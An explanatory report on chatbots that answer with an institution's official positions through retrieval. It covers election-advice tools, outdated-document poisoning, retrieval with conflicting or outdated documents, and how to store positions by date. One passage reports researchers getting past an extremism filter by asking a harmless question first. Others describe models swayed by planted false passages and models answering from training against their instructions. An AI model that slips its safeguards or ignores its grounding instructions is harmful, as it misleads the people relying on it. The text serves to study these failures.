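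The Help Desk could go wrong in the same way. If its knowledge base contained Calder Bay's promise to make cycling "easy and affordable" but not the list of fares, it might infer that bicycles travel free on the ferries. Each sentence before that conclusion could accurately summarize a real document.

WAHLWEISE made a similar unsupported inference about strikes. The centre-right CDU had declared itself neutral on a statement calling for legal limits on the right to strike in critical infrastructure. Under one phrasing, the tool reported that the party agreed, because it favoured modern working-time models and might therefore be open to limiting strikes. Under the other phrasing, it treated the lack of a position as opposition, reporting that the party disagreed because nothing suggested that it wanted such limits.

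### What the 25% measures

The test compared the tools' answers with the parties' Wahl-O-Mat replies, which the tools did not necessarily have. Before state elections in September 2024, Martin Schiele, whose company developed WAHLWEISE, told heise online's *Electorally* that his team had started from Wahl-O-Mat questions but had not always found a concrete answer in the election programmes. His remark predates the study, but it would be a reasonable defence against some of the findings.

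Some of the replies would have been hard to guess from any other text. TU Dortmund's *Analyse von KI-Wahlhilfen* (2025) reproduces the Greens' full reply to the statement that Germany should push for an end to the EU's increased tariffs on Chinese electric cars. The Greens agreed with the statement, but in their explanation they complained about unfair competition from Chinese subsidies, supported the European Commission in its negotiations with China, and called tariffs a last resort. Someone who read only the explanation could easily conclude that the party wanted to keep the tariffs for now.

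Wahl.Chat first answered that the Greens were probably against ending the tariffs. Two days later, it answered the same question by saying that its material contained no explicit position. A member of the research team called both answers wrong in a press release from TU Dortmund (2025). Both differed from the party's reply, but the second may have accurately reported what the tool had found. Operators should want an AI representative to answer this way when its knowledge base lacks the official position.

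Missing documents do not explain every error. The centre-left SPD's election programme explicitly supported continued military aid to Ukraine. But when asked about this in two phrasings, WAHLWEISE answered once that the party had no clear position and once that it disagreed with such aid. Either the search missed the passage or the model failed to use it.

The study also tested old and changing systems. Wahl.Chat used a GPT-4 model from OpenAI and added results from a web search. TUM's *Wahl.chat* describes it as a student project. WAHLWEISE used Llama 3, an open model from Meta. When the researchers repeated some questions between 18 and 21 February, they could not reproduce all their results, especially for Wahl.Chat.

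Neither tool spoke for a party. An outsider that summarizes five parties has to work from what they have published, while a party that builds its own AI representative can add its 38 replies to the knowledge base. The 25% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often such a representative would misstate the party's position. It is better evidence of what happens when a system answers from related documents without having the one that contains the answer.

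### Three error rates

A system can misstate an official position in three ways that researchers and vendors often report as a single rate. Suppose that riders ask the Help Desk about taking things on the ferries:

| Error | What the search returns | What the Help Desk answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful to the passage | "Folding bicycles travel free on the ferries" | Folding bicycles cost $2 |
| Faithful to the wrong passage | "All bicycles travel free", from the rules for buses | Your bicycle travels free on the ferry |
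| Inferred beyond any passage | The bicycle charge, although the rider asked about an electric scooter | Scooters cost $2, because they take up as much room as a bicycle |

A better model should reduce unfaithful answers, and a better search should reduce answers from the wrong passage. Calder Bay can prevent the answer about scooters only by adopting a rule on scooters or by getting the Help Desk to decline to answer.

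The errors also show up in different tests. A faithfulness test compares the answer with the passages that the search returned, while an accuracy test compares it with the official position. Suppose the Help Desk gives 1,000 answers to questions on which Calder Bay has a position. In 20 it contradicts a correct passage, and in 30 it accurately repeats a wrong one. In another 50 it goes beyond the passages, but 40 of those guesses happen to match the official position. The faithfulness test would find 70 faults (20 + 50), and the accuracy test would find 60 (20 + 30 + 10). Although the totals are close, only 30 answers (20 + 10) would fail both tests.

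The FDP answer would probably fail both. But it might pass a lenient faithfulness test, because a model acting as judge could rate the inference as reasonable.

Inferences can be far less reasonable than that. WAHLWEISE had a filter for extremist subjects, which the researchers got round by asking a harmless question first. They then asked which party was most likely to share the values of the "Free National Socialists", misspelling the name, and the tool named the FDP. Its answer referred to the party's liberal outlook and associated this with "free thinking", though the word "free" was the party's only real link to the "Free National Socialists".

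An earlier study, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), tested legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that searched legal databases before answering. It used more than 200 legal questions and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. The products hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, although some vendors had promised hallucination-free citations. The figures do not separate errors caused by the search from errors caused by the model, and they are now mainly of historical interest because the models behind the products have changed.

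### Why better search did not give better answers

Mathur and colleagues' work on AI policy documents shows how far faithfulness and accuracy can diverge. They tested their small language model on 300 questions drawn from expert commentary. It scored 0.581 for accuracy with no documents and 0.605 with an ordinary search, so grounding improved accuracy very little.

They then trained the model on human judgements about which of two answers was better. Its faithfulness score rose from 0.78 to 0.80, but its accuracy with the same search fell to 0.601. When they combined this model with a search component trained on AI policy, accuracy fell to 0.559, lower than with no documents.

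The trained versions of the search ranked the first relevant passage higher but found fewer relevant passages overall. The original version returned about 59% of them in its top 20 results, and the trained versions returned 48% to 51%. A question that compares two laws needs passages from both, so putting one relevant passage at the top may not be enough. These figures come from only 50 test questions, so small differences may not mean much.

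Some questions also contained conditions that a similarity search handles badly. If someone asks for policies on facial recognition except those from one authority, the search may still rank that authority's policies first, because they closely resemble a question that names it.

A few policy researchers reviewed the system's answers and found that they usually captured the main themes and cited relevant passages. But the answers overstated how far Turkey's AI strategy sorts AI systems by risk. The European Union's AI law does sort them that way, which may be the source of the error.

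A larger model would probably score better. When the right document was missing, though, it would receive the same related but unhelpful passages, and might then abstain or write a more persuasive guess.

### What current models do with the right passage

Researchers can find out how much of the error comes from the model by giving it the right passage directly instead of relying on search. Chalkidis (2024) did this in *Investigating LLMs as Voting Assistants via Contextual Augmentation*, using 30 statements from a questionnaire for the European Parliament elections. The Mixtral model matched the parties' answers 82% of the time from its training alone. Web search raised this by about three percentage points, while passages that experts had picked for each party and statement raised it to 91%.

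Chalkidis also tried limiting the search to the manifestos of seven Europe-wide parties. This was only 1.5 points better than searching the web, partly because the manifestos did not always contain a closely relevant passage. A collection of official documents may therefore not cover the questions people ask, as Schiele's team also found.

Newer models do better when given the right passage. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash in May and June 2026 on the 38 German statements from the Dortmund study and on statements from the 2025 Dutch election. For each statement, they gave the model the party's own reasons, rewritten by another model as a passage of four to six sentences. They then varied the passage to see how the models responded.

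Three smaller models judged every answer with a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it captured the party's stance, added unsupported claims, praised the party, or expressed more certainty than the passage justified. The average scores for Germany were:

| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| The party's reasons, clearly stated | 97% |
| The same reasons among four irrelevant passages | Within 1 point of 97% |
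| The reasons of a party with very different views, under this party's name | Within 1 point of 97% |
| No passage on the question | 86% |
| A vague version of the party's reasons | 85% |
| The party's reasons and a conflicting passage | 80% |

The 97% score averages faithfulness with political neutrality and appropriate certainty, so an answer could lose marks for softening a party's language while getting its position right. The remaining 3% is therefore not the share of positions that the models misstated. No person checked the judges' verdicts. The test was also easy, because each clear passage opened with a sentence such as "The CDU/CSU supports this measure". Still, the result suggests that current models rarely misreport a plainly worded position when given the text. The 25% that Dormuth and colleagues found seems to have come more from what the tools were given to read, or from their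 older models.

The high score with irrelevant passages is also encouraging for the Help Desk, because it suggests that a current model can pick out the right passage when the search also returns four others on similar subjects. Peters and colleagues warn that this does not prove models cope with poor search results in general, since real results can be vague, contradictory and irrelevant at once.

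The models differed most when they had no passage on the question. Their instructions were to use the supplied text and to say so if it did not contain the answer. GPT-5.4 abstained every time. Claude and Qwen usually said that the information was missing, but often answered from their training anyway. 93% of Claude's extra answers and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position.

An answer that is right 93% of the time might satisfy a voter, but relying on such answers is riskier for an institution, because they look authorized even though nobody at the institution supplied them. The high rate also depends on the position not having changed since the model was trained. Peters and colleagues think the models did well partly because their training data ended close to the elections.

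The models also handled vague passages poorly. One rewritten passage called support for Ukraine a core task that required serious thought, without indicating whether the party was for or against military aid. The models flagged such passages as unclear in only 61% of cases, and the judges found unsupported claims in 24% of the answers. The average score of 85% hides these figures because it also rewards political neutrality, which the models maintained almost throughout.

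This is a further reason to have an AI representative quote a deliberately vague statement instead of paraphrasing it.

Giving the model an explicit "unknown" option may help. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used RAG to extract parties' positions from their 2024 manifestos. The prompt allowed only three answers: the party agreed, it disagreed, or its official position was unknown according to the document. The researchers report that passage length did not affect the results, apart from rare discrepancies that they settled by reading the text themselves. This consistency does not show that the answers were right, but the third option at least removes the pressure to choose between yes and no, which were the only answers allowed in the question put to Wahl.Chat.

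Operators of real AI representatives cannot give the model the right passage for each question, so they should expect lower accuracy than in these tests.

### When the document and the model's training disagree

A model that has learned an answer in training may not accept a different one from a document. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, measured how often it does. They tested 15 systems, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, mostly on trivia questions:

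1. They asked each question without any documents and kept the questions that the system answered correctly.
2. They took a passage that supported the correct answer and altered one statement in it to support a specific wrong answer.
3. They gave the system the altered passage and asked again.
4. They counted how often the system switched to the wrong answer.

A strict instruction told the system to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. A permissive one allowed it to rely on its own knowledge when that conflicted with the documents. In one case, a system that had correctly answered "Tomb Raider" received a passage altered to support "Uncharted", another video game. It kept its answer under the permissive instruction but switched to "Uncharted" under the strict one.

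On one set of trivia questions, GPT-5.6 switched to the wrong answer about 20% of the time under the strict instruction and 8% under the permissive one. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were about 16% and 6%. Four small open models averaged 37% and 25%, and four systems trained specifically to use search averaged 48% and 38%. Every system switched more often under the strict instruction, both on these questions and on medical questions in English and Chinese.

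Zhou and colleagues treat switching to the document's answer as a failure because the altered passages were false. For an institution, the document, such as a list of fares, is usually right, and a model that sticks to its training is wrong. By that standard, GPT-5.6 did poorly. Even when the instruction put the documents first, it adopted the document's answer in only about one case in five. In the rest, it kept its original answer, hedged or gave some other reply.

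These results seem to conflict with those of Peters and colleagues, whose models readily reported one party's reasons as another party's position. Differences between the tests may explain this. Zhou and colleagues altered only one statement in each passage, about a well-known fact, so the models had strong reasons to suspect an error. Peters and colleagues replaced the whole passage, and they asked about party positions, which models have probably learned less firmly than the names of famous video games. In this respect, a small ferry line's bicycle charge is more like a party position, though a famous national rule, such as a retirement age, may be closer to trivia.

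As long as a position stays the same, the document and the model's training will usually agree, so the choice of instruction makes little difference to accuracy. The seven commercial systems that Zhou and colleagues tested averaged about 90% on trivia under both instructions when the passages were unaltered. Some of the answers marked wrong were correct, but the scoring software didn't recognize them because they were worded differently.

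The strict instruction is still the natural choice for an AI representative, but it makes the institution rely more on its own proofreading. If someone at Calder Bay types "$20" instead of "$2" in the fare list, a system with the permissive instruction might detect that the price is odd for a bicycle, while one with the strict instruction is more likely to quote riders $20.

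## Does a grounded system follow the new position after a change?

Every change of position leaves old documents behind, so they are a more predictable source of error than a typing mistake in the fare list. When Calder Bay extends its lost-property period from 30 to 60 days on 1 June, a 2024 leaflet that gives 30 days may still be in the knowledge base. If the search returns that leaflet, an instruction to put the documents first makes the system more likely to give the old period.

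### How an old document spoils a correct answer

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how often an outdated document makes a model wrongly answer a question it would have got right without any document. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. Each case has a question, a current answer, a superseded answer, and a short document supporting each answer. The outdated documents were genuine, and accurate until the guidance changed.

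The test has three steps:

1. Ask the model the question without any document, and keep only the questions it answers correctly.
2. Insert the outdated document and ask again.
3. Count the answers that are no longer correct.

The poisoning rate of a model *m* is then

$$P_m=\frac{1}{|E_m|}\sum_{i\in E_m}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_{m,i}\neq y_i^{*}\right]$$

Here *E* is the set of questions the model answered correctly in the first step, *ŷ* is its answer after reading the outdated document, and *y\** is the current answer. The bracket equals 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they match. If a model gets 50 questions right unaided and 20 of those wrong after reading the old documents, its rate is 20/50, or 40%. Questions the model got wrong from the start don't count, so the rate measures only errors the document caused.

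The wording around the document made a large difference. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each answered just over 50 medical questions under four versions of the prompt. One version introduced the document neutrally, as retrieved documentation from a certain year. Another called it the "most current" documentation. The other two added an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge.

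| Prompt | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral heading | 30% | 37% |
| "Most current" heading | 34% | 61% |
| Neutral heading, told to follow the document | 66% | 75% |
| "Most current" heading, told to follow the document | 66% | 76% |

With the neutral heading, adding the instruction made 19 more answers wrong in each model and corrected none. But roughly a third of the answers had already become wrong without it, so leaving the instruction out would not stop the Help Desk from giving wrong answers based on an old leaflet.

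Ahmed and colleagues then ran the strongest version of the prompt in all four fields and added two models about ten times as large. Poisoning ranged from 66% to 91% in medicine, 20% to 62% in law, 41% to 54% in platform policy and 17% to 35% in software. Platform policy is probably closest to a company's own rules. The larger models did not do consistently better; Llama-70B had the highest rate in medicine and the lowest in software.

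The same instruction worked well when the models received the current document instead of the old one. On the 87 medical questions, six open models corrected between 97% and 100% of the answers they had got wrong unaided, and none of their correct answers became wrong. If the search returns only the new lost-property rule, the Help Desk will very likely state that rule.

These models date from 2024, but the newer GPT-5.5 also followed outdated documents, especially in medicine. Without documents, it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly in every field, yet one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It lost fewer correct answers in other fields: 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Ahmed and colleagues do not report which instruction GPT-5.5 received. If it was explicitly told to follow the document, it did more or less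 what the prompt asked, and the 74 answers are weaker evidence about its judgement than they seem.

Recognizing that a document was outdated did not stop models from following it either. In a separate test, Llama-8B had to label each medical document as current, superseded or uncertain. It labelled all 87 outdated documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Of the 53 questions it could answer correctly unaided, it got 35 wrong when told to follow documents it had labelled superseded. Qwen-7B labelled most of the outdated documents uncertain and followed them about as often as Llama-8B did. The labels and answers came from separate prompts, so the models answered without their labels in the prompt. An operator could try asking for the label first and adding it to the prompt, but a model that mislabels nearly half of the current documents would give many false alarms.

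### A date is not an end date

One obvious remedy is to date every document. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 50 reversals for which official sources established when the old guidance had stopped applying. They showed each model the old document twice, with the same question and the same two possible answers, and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. The old answer was right on the earlier date because the old guidance was still in force, but the guidance had lapsed by the later date.

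They scored each model by how much more often it chose the old answer on the earlier date than on the later one:

$$G_m=R_m(\text{in force})-R_m(\text{lapsed})$$

*R* is the share of questions on which the model gave the old answer. A perfect model scores 100 points, and a model that ignores the date scores 0. One version of the test gave the models only dates. The other two also stated explicitly when the guidance stopped applying, in a sentence or a small table.

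| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

With dates alone, Qwen-72B switched from the old answer to the new one on 6 of the 50 items and Llama-70B on 7. With an explicit end of validity, Qwen-72B switched on all 50 items in both the sentence and table formats, and Llama-70B switched on 47 with the sentence and 50 with the table.

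The poor result with dates alone is understandable, because a leaflet dated 2024 and a question dated 10 July 2026 don't show whether the rule changed in between. Only a model that had learned about the change in training could tell. If the leaflet includes the words "valid until 31 May 2026", the model only has to compare two dates, which the larger models did almost perfectly.

Experiments on the internal computations of the two larger models support this reading. Ahmed and colleagues copied the values that a model had computed at the question's date in one prompt into the other prompt, where that date was later. This shifted most of the model's preference back to the old answer, while copying the values at the document's date had almost no effect. The parts of the network that carried the effect also helped with ordinary comparisons of dates and quantities. These experiments used at most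 20 items per model, chosen because the model had already behaved as expected on them.

The test was also easier than the Help Desk's work would be. Each question came with two possible answers, so a model that rejected the old one had only the current one left. A Help Desk that received only the expired leaflet could tell that 30 days no longer applied, but it couldn't learn from the leaflet that the current figure is 60. The best it could do is refer the rider to staff, and it would have to recognize that it should do this instead of guessing.

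### Moving newer documents up the list

Another remedy is to keep old documents from reaching the model. Ahmed and colleagues tried a reranker that took the four documents closest in meaning to the question and ranked them by a score that gives equal weight to meaning and age:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{similarity}+\text{recency}}{2}+\frac{\text{bonus}}{10}$$

Similarity is the cosine similarity between the document and the question. Recency is the document's year on a scale from 0 for the oldest in the index to 1 for the newest. The bonus is 1 if the text has explicit wording about replacing earlier guidance, and 0 if not.

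In the toy example of lost property, the old rule ranked first because its similarity was 0.999 and the new rule's was 0.996. Assume that Calder Bay's documents run from 2006 to 2026. The 2024 leaflet containing the old rule then gets 0.9 for its year and a total of about 0.95, while the new rule gets 1 for its year and a total of about 1.00, so the new rule ranks first. But if the web team moves the leaflet to a new site in 2026 and the software dates it 2026, both documents get 1 for their year and the old rule narrowly ranks first again. Adding a sentence such as "This replaces the 30-day rule" to the new rule would put it back in first place, unless the leaflet contains a similar sentence about the rule before it.

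The benefit was modest. For each question, the index held one current document and two outdated ones. With correct dates, reranking reduced poisoning in law and medicine by 4.6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen-7B and GPT-4o, but rates remained between 53% and 61%. Without dates, poisoning fell by 1 to 4 points in three of the four comparisons and rose slightly in the fourth. With wrong dates, the reranker never selected the current document, so it performed worse than an ordinary search.

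### Should the model follow the documents?

When an institution changes its position, the old version remains in the model's training data and in the institution's own files. Instructing the model to follow the documents protects against the version from training, but the instruction applies equally to outdated documents, so the model can still give the old position.

Instructing a model to rely only on the supplied document can be very effective. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models one-sentence documents containing false answers to questions such as who directed a certain film. When the prompt told the models to rely only on the document, they gave its answer practically every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the document's answer 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet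 4.6 8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%. Two open models gave the document's answer more often, Llama 4 Maverick 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%. This part of the study used only 100 questions.

That seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.6 adopted the document's answer in only about one case in five under a strict instruction. But they altered only one statement in each passage. Jeripity Venkata points to a similar pattern in older experiments, where models often rejected a passage in which researchers had swapped one name but nearly always accepted a fluent, newly written passage. An institution's old leaflet doesn't look altered, because all of it was once true. The new rule doesn't look altered either, so a model should accept both readily.

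The model is also less likely to adopt a document's answer after giving its own. GPT-5.5 adopted the false document's answer 98% of the time when it was shown the document straight away, with no instruction about which source to trust. When it first answered the question from its training and then received the document, the figure fell to 84%, and to 71% for the best-known subjects. A Help Desk should therefore search before its first answer, because if it answers a rider from memory and searches only when the rider objects, it may keep giving the old period.

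The two instructions would lead the Help Desk to these answers after 1 June:

| Search returns | Period learned in training | Told to follow documents | Told to prefer its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rule (60 days) | 30 days | 60 days, correct | 30 days, wrong |
| Old leaflet (30 days) | 60 days | 30 days, wrong | 60 days, correct |
| Old leaflet (30 days) | 30 days | 30 days, wrong | 30 days, wrong |

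The poisoning rate covers only the second row, since it leaves out every question the model couldn't answer correctly by itself. That row will be nearly empty for Calder Bay in July, because no model trained in the spring could have learned a rule that began in June. It will fill only if later models happen to learn the new period from Calder Bay's website.

A model that follows the retrieved documents is right about as often as the search returns the current one, and a model that relies on its training is right about as often as that training included the change. The choice between them depends on which rate is higher. On recent medical reversals, the twelve models that Ahmed and colleagues tested without documents were right between 61% and 90% of the time. A health ministry with a neglected archive might therefore do better, for a while, with a model that relies on its training. Calder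 Bay would not, and neither would most companies, parties or politicians' offices, because their changes of position get far less coverage than national medical guidance.

Jeripity Venkata also suggests instructing the model to check unverified sources against its own knowledge. This could help against planted falsehoods, although the study didn't test it against real attacks. For an institution, it would bring back the problem that grounding was meant to solve, because a model that checks the new lost-property rule against its training will find the old figure of 30 days.

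A better instruction would tell the Help Desk to follow documents whose stated validity covers the date in question, and to refer the rider to staff if there are none. The results with explicit end dates suggest that a large model could do this, provided someone at Calder Bay has written the end date down.

### When old and new arrive together

In the main poisoning test, the model received a single, outdated document. A real search often returns several, so the Help Desk might well receive the new rule along with the old leaflet.

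Giving a model the current version alongside the outdated one can help a great deal. In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two models write code that used 17 functions whose required inputs had recently changed. When the prompt included only the old definition, one model wrote calls in the old form for 15 of the functions and the other for 13. They never did so with only the current definition, and did so much less often with both, whichever came first. The models also never used the old form when given no definition, but only one of the 17 results was correct, so removing the documents altogether did not solve the problem. Seventeen functions is a tiny sample, and the surrounding code may have given the models clues about which definition fitted.

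Results were worse in a test closer to the case of official positions. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded a revoked policy and its replacement into five memory systems, programs that store facts for AI agents between sessions. One revoked policy, for example, allowed a software release after a single reviewer had approved it. Two of the systems returned both policies, and both ranked the revoked one first in every scenario. In more than 40% of trials, agents then took the action that the new policy forbade. The agents received the text of each policy but not its date or status, so they could not tell which was in force.

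In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on the open web. They gave 13 models web search and 144 questions with fast-changing answers, selected from three existing test sets. GPT-5.4 did best, with 70% correct compared with 49% without search. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 65% and Claude Opus 4.6 49%. Scores also depended on the search tool. When GPT-5.4 used two outside search tools instead of OpenAI's own, it scored 41% and 36%, lower than without search.

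They then traced each failure of the two best models:

1. They checked whether the search had returned the information needed for the answer.
2. They gave the model only the pages that contained the answer. If it still failed, they blamed its reading of those pages.
3. If it succeeded, they added back the other pages from its search. If it now failed, they blamed distraction.

Errors after the search contributed to 89% of GPT-5.4's failures and all of Gemini's. The search itself, or the wording of the query, contributed to only 28% and 23%, respectively. Some failures had both causes. Distraction by conflicting pages was the main problem. These figures exclude cases where the model was right and the answer key was wrong, mostly because the true answer had changed since the key was written.

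To find out which pages distract a model, Hu and colleagues gave three models a fixed set of documents for each question. The set always included the ones with the right answer, alongside up to 20 others. For GPT-5.4-mini the results were:

| Documents added to the correct ones | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Outdated ones | 65% |
| Outdated ones and ones that answer a similar question | 56% |
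| The same kinds, plus old pages with new dates and pages with invented facts | 43% |
| The same set, with web addresses hidden | 34% |

Outdated documents alone lowered the three models' scores by only 6 to 7.5 points. The prompt here included a warning that the documents would conflict, the dates, and an instruction to give the latest value that still held. This prompt is nearly the opposite of telling a model to follow whatever it receives, which may explain much of the difference from the poisoning rates. The presence of the current document probably explains much of the rest.

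The other distractions have close counterparts at Calder Bay. A rule on property left on buses answers a question much like the rider's, and if it is newer than the ferry rule, a model that looks for the latest document may mistake it for an update. When the web team moves the leaflet to a new site, it creates an old page with a new date. Invented facts should be rare in an institution's own files, so the last two rows matter more to systems that search the open web. The mini model also got 29% of the questions wrong without distractions, partly because many of them require several steps of reasoning, which makes them much harder than a question about lost property.

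Having the right information was not enough in either study. GPT-5.5 gave up correct answers it had learned in training, and GPT-5.4 missed correct answers on the pages it had found. Both studies also show that these systems depend on the dates attached to documents. Wrong dates made the reranker choose an outdated document every time, and accuracy fell by 7 points when Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of current and outdated documents.

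The two studies differ on whether it helps to have the model judge its documents first. In the test by Ahmed and colleagues, Llama-8B's labels were too unreliable to be much use. Hu and colleagues had newer models discard irrelevant, superseded or untrustworthy documents before answering. This raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43% to 58% on the set with redated and invented pages, but when the only distractions were outdated documents, the score fell from 65% to 63%. This filtering would probably help the Help Desk set aside the rule for buses, but it is less likely to help it discard the leaflet.

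## How should positions be stored so that a change takes effect?

If the lost-property leaflet had included the words "valid until 31 May 2026", a large model would probably have ignored it in July. But nobody could have written that date in 2024, because the board had not yet changed the rule. An end date becomes known only when a new position replaces the old one, so someone has to record it then, and a position register gives them a place to do that.

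### What a register entry contains

Suppose that an association of small breweries backs a Bottle Deposit Bill on 1 March. On 25 May its board decides to withdraw that support from 1 June, and the association announces this on 1 June. The register then has two entries:

| Field | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Approved wording | "The association supports the Bottle Deposit Bill." | "The association no longer supports the Bottle Deposit Bill. It takes no position for or against it." |
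| Owner | Policy director | Policy director |
| Scope | The association, but not its individual members | The same |
| Valid from | 1 March | 1 June |
| Published | 1 March | 1 June |
| Replaces | Nothing | The first entry |
| Exceptions | The association does not support the deposit on kegs | None |
| What may be said about the change | Nothing, as this is the first position | "The board withdrew its support because amendments added a fee for small breweries." |

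The second entry needs the most careful wording. A model given only the information that the board has withdrawn its support may answer that the association opposes the bill, much as WAHLWEISE treated the CDU's lack of a position on strikes as opposition. The entry's second sentence is meant to prevent this.

The board adopted both positions, but staff need an owner who can correct an entry and answer the questions it doesn't cover. The owner should be a post rather than a named person, because people leave.

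The exception belongs in the same entry as the rule. An entry is short enough for the software to index as a single passage, so a search that finds support for the bill also finds the objection to the keg deposit.

The publication date and the effective date are the same here, but they can differ. Calder Bay announced its bicycle charge before the charge began, so a rider who asked in late March about the April price should have heard "$2".

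The last field gives the representative a reason to state, so it doesn't have to make one up. It also limits what the representative can reveal. For example, if the board split seven to five, the register doesn't need to include the vote.

Xu attaches some of these fields to every passage in a knowledge base: when the passage starts and stops being valid, which passage it replaces, which passage replaced it, and a status such as "active" or "archived". Xu doesn't include an owner or an approved statement about the change, so an institution would have to add both.

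### Three questions about the bill

The association's AI representative should give these answers:

| Asked on | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Do you support the bill? | Yes, except for the deposit on kegs. |
| 2 June | Do you support the bill? | No. The association withdrew its support on 1 June, and takes no position for or against the bill. |
| 2 June | Did you support it in April? | Yes, except for the deposit on kegs. The association supported it from 1 March to 31 May. |

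Ordinary software can choose the right entry before the language model writes anything. It needs the day on which someone asks, *t*, and the day that the question is about, *a*. Each entry *r* has a publication date *p* and a start date *s*. The entry to use is

$$r^{*}=\underset{r:\;p_r\le t,\;s_r\le a}{\arg\max}\; s_r$$

The software ignores every entry that the association has not yet published and every entry that starts after the date the question is about. It then uses the remaining entry with the latest start date. On 28 May only the first entry is public, so the answer is yes. On 2 June both are public and the second started later, so the answer is no. For the question about April, the software ignores the second entry because it starts in June.

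The formula needs no end date, which avoids leaking a change before it takes effect. If someone added "valid until 31 May" to the first entry straight after the vote, the representative could tell a caller on 28 May that the association supports the bill until the end of the month. From 1 June, the software can safely work out the end date from the second entry and add it to the first, which helps because large models do much better with an explicit end date. When a position lapses without a successor, a new entry is needed to state that the association no longer has a position.

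The answer on 28 May is true only because the board chose to withdraw its support from 1 June. If the board had ended its support immediately, "yes" would have been false for a week. The representative would have had to refer callers to staff, and they could have guessed that something had changed when it suddenly refused to answer a question it had answered the day before. Boards should therefore let a new position start when they announce it, and keep the time between decision and announcement short.

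Even then, "yes" could mislead a member of parliament who wants to know whether the association will still back the bill at a vote in late June. The representative can reply that it states only current positions. It should answer every question about the future this way, all year, so that the reply reveals nothing in the last week of May.

Working out which date a question refers to is harder than choosing the entry for that date. "In April" is easy, but "when the bill was introduced" requires knowing the date of introduction. "Did you support the bill this year?" covers both entries, so the right answer gives both with their dates.

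### Deleting the old text, or keeping it

Deleting the old position on 1 June is the simplest way to stop the representative from repeating it, but this also removes the information needed to answer the question about April. The only statement left is that the association does not support the bill, so the model may well answer "No". The association would then appear to be denying something anyone can look up, because the press release of 1 March is still in newspapers' archives.

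If the association keeps the press release without marking it as out of date, its AI representative may answer a question about the current position incorrectly. A search may return the release as readily as the withdrawal, and nothing in the sentence "The association supports the Bottle Deposit Bill" shows that the position has changed.

Xu's system archives superseded passages instead of deleting them, and lowers their ranking. In a test with invented company policies and 138 questions, the share of outdated answers fell from 35.0% to 13.3%.

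The ranking formula has a feature that would suit official positions badly. It combines four scores:

$$\text{score}=0.35\,\text{similarity}+0.25\,\text{freshness}+0.25\,\text{confidence}+0.15\,\text{links}$$

A passage's freshness drops to 0.05 once its validity has ended, but it also halves every 30 days while the passage is still valid. Confidence halves at the same rate, starting at 0.90 for a policy document and 0.30 for a chat message. By 28 May the association's support for the bill is 88 days old, so its freshness is down to 0.13 and its confidence to 0.12, which together add 0.06 to its score. A colleague's chat message from the day before, mentioning a rumour about the vote, would get 0.32 from the same two parts. If both were equally similar to the question and nobody had rated or linked either, the chat message would rank above the association's position.

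Operators can change these settings, and Xu recommends tuning them. Fading may suit news or meeting notes, where older information is usually less reliable. But an official position stays fully in force until its last day, so the software should use it or leave it out according to the dates in the register.

### How VersionRAG keeps versions apart

An institution with thousands of old documents may not want to link every version by hand. VersionRAG, which Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst introduced in October 2025, does this automatically. Before anyone asks a question, the software

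1. has a language model read the first pages of each file and extract its title, type and version,
2. groups the files that are versions of the same document, and sorts the documents by subject,
3. puts the versions of each document in order,
4. splits each version into passages, and stores each passage with a label for its document and version, and
5. records what changed between one version and the next.

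For the last step, it uses the document's change log if there is one. Otherwise it compares the two texts and has a language model describe the differences. The result is a graph (a network of linked records) with five levels: subjects, documents, versions, passages and changes.

A language model first classifies each question and identifies which document and version it concerns. For questions about what a version contains, the software searches only the passages labeled with that version. For questions about which versions exist, it reads the list of versions. For questions about what changed or when, it looks up the recorded changes.

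Recording changes in advance helps because some of them aren't stated in any document. If one edition of a manual mentions a setting and the previous edition doesn't, neither edition contains the sentence "This setting is new". When the researchers removed the recorded changes, the system got more questions about changes wrong, and about 88% of its failures on them were confident wrong answers instead of abstentions. The association's register also records changes, in its fields for the position replaced and for what may be said about the change.

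The original test had 100 questions about 34 files of software documentation, totaling over 700 pages. With the DeepSeek-R1 70B model, VersionRAG answered 90% correctly and plain RAG answered 58%. Forty of the questions did not depend on the version, so the 58% overstates how well plain RAG handled versions. On the 20 questions about the content of a particular version, plain RAG scored 55% and VersionRAG scored 100%. But VersionRAG depended on a capable model. With the much smaller Llama 3 8B, it scored 55% overall and plain RAG scored 47%.

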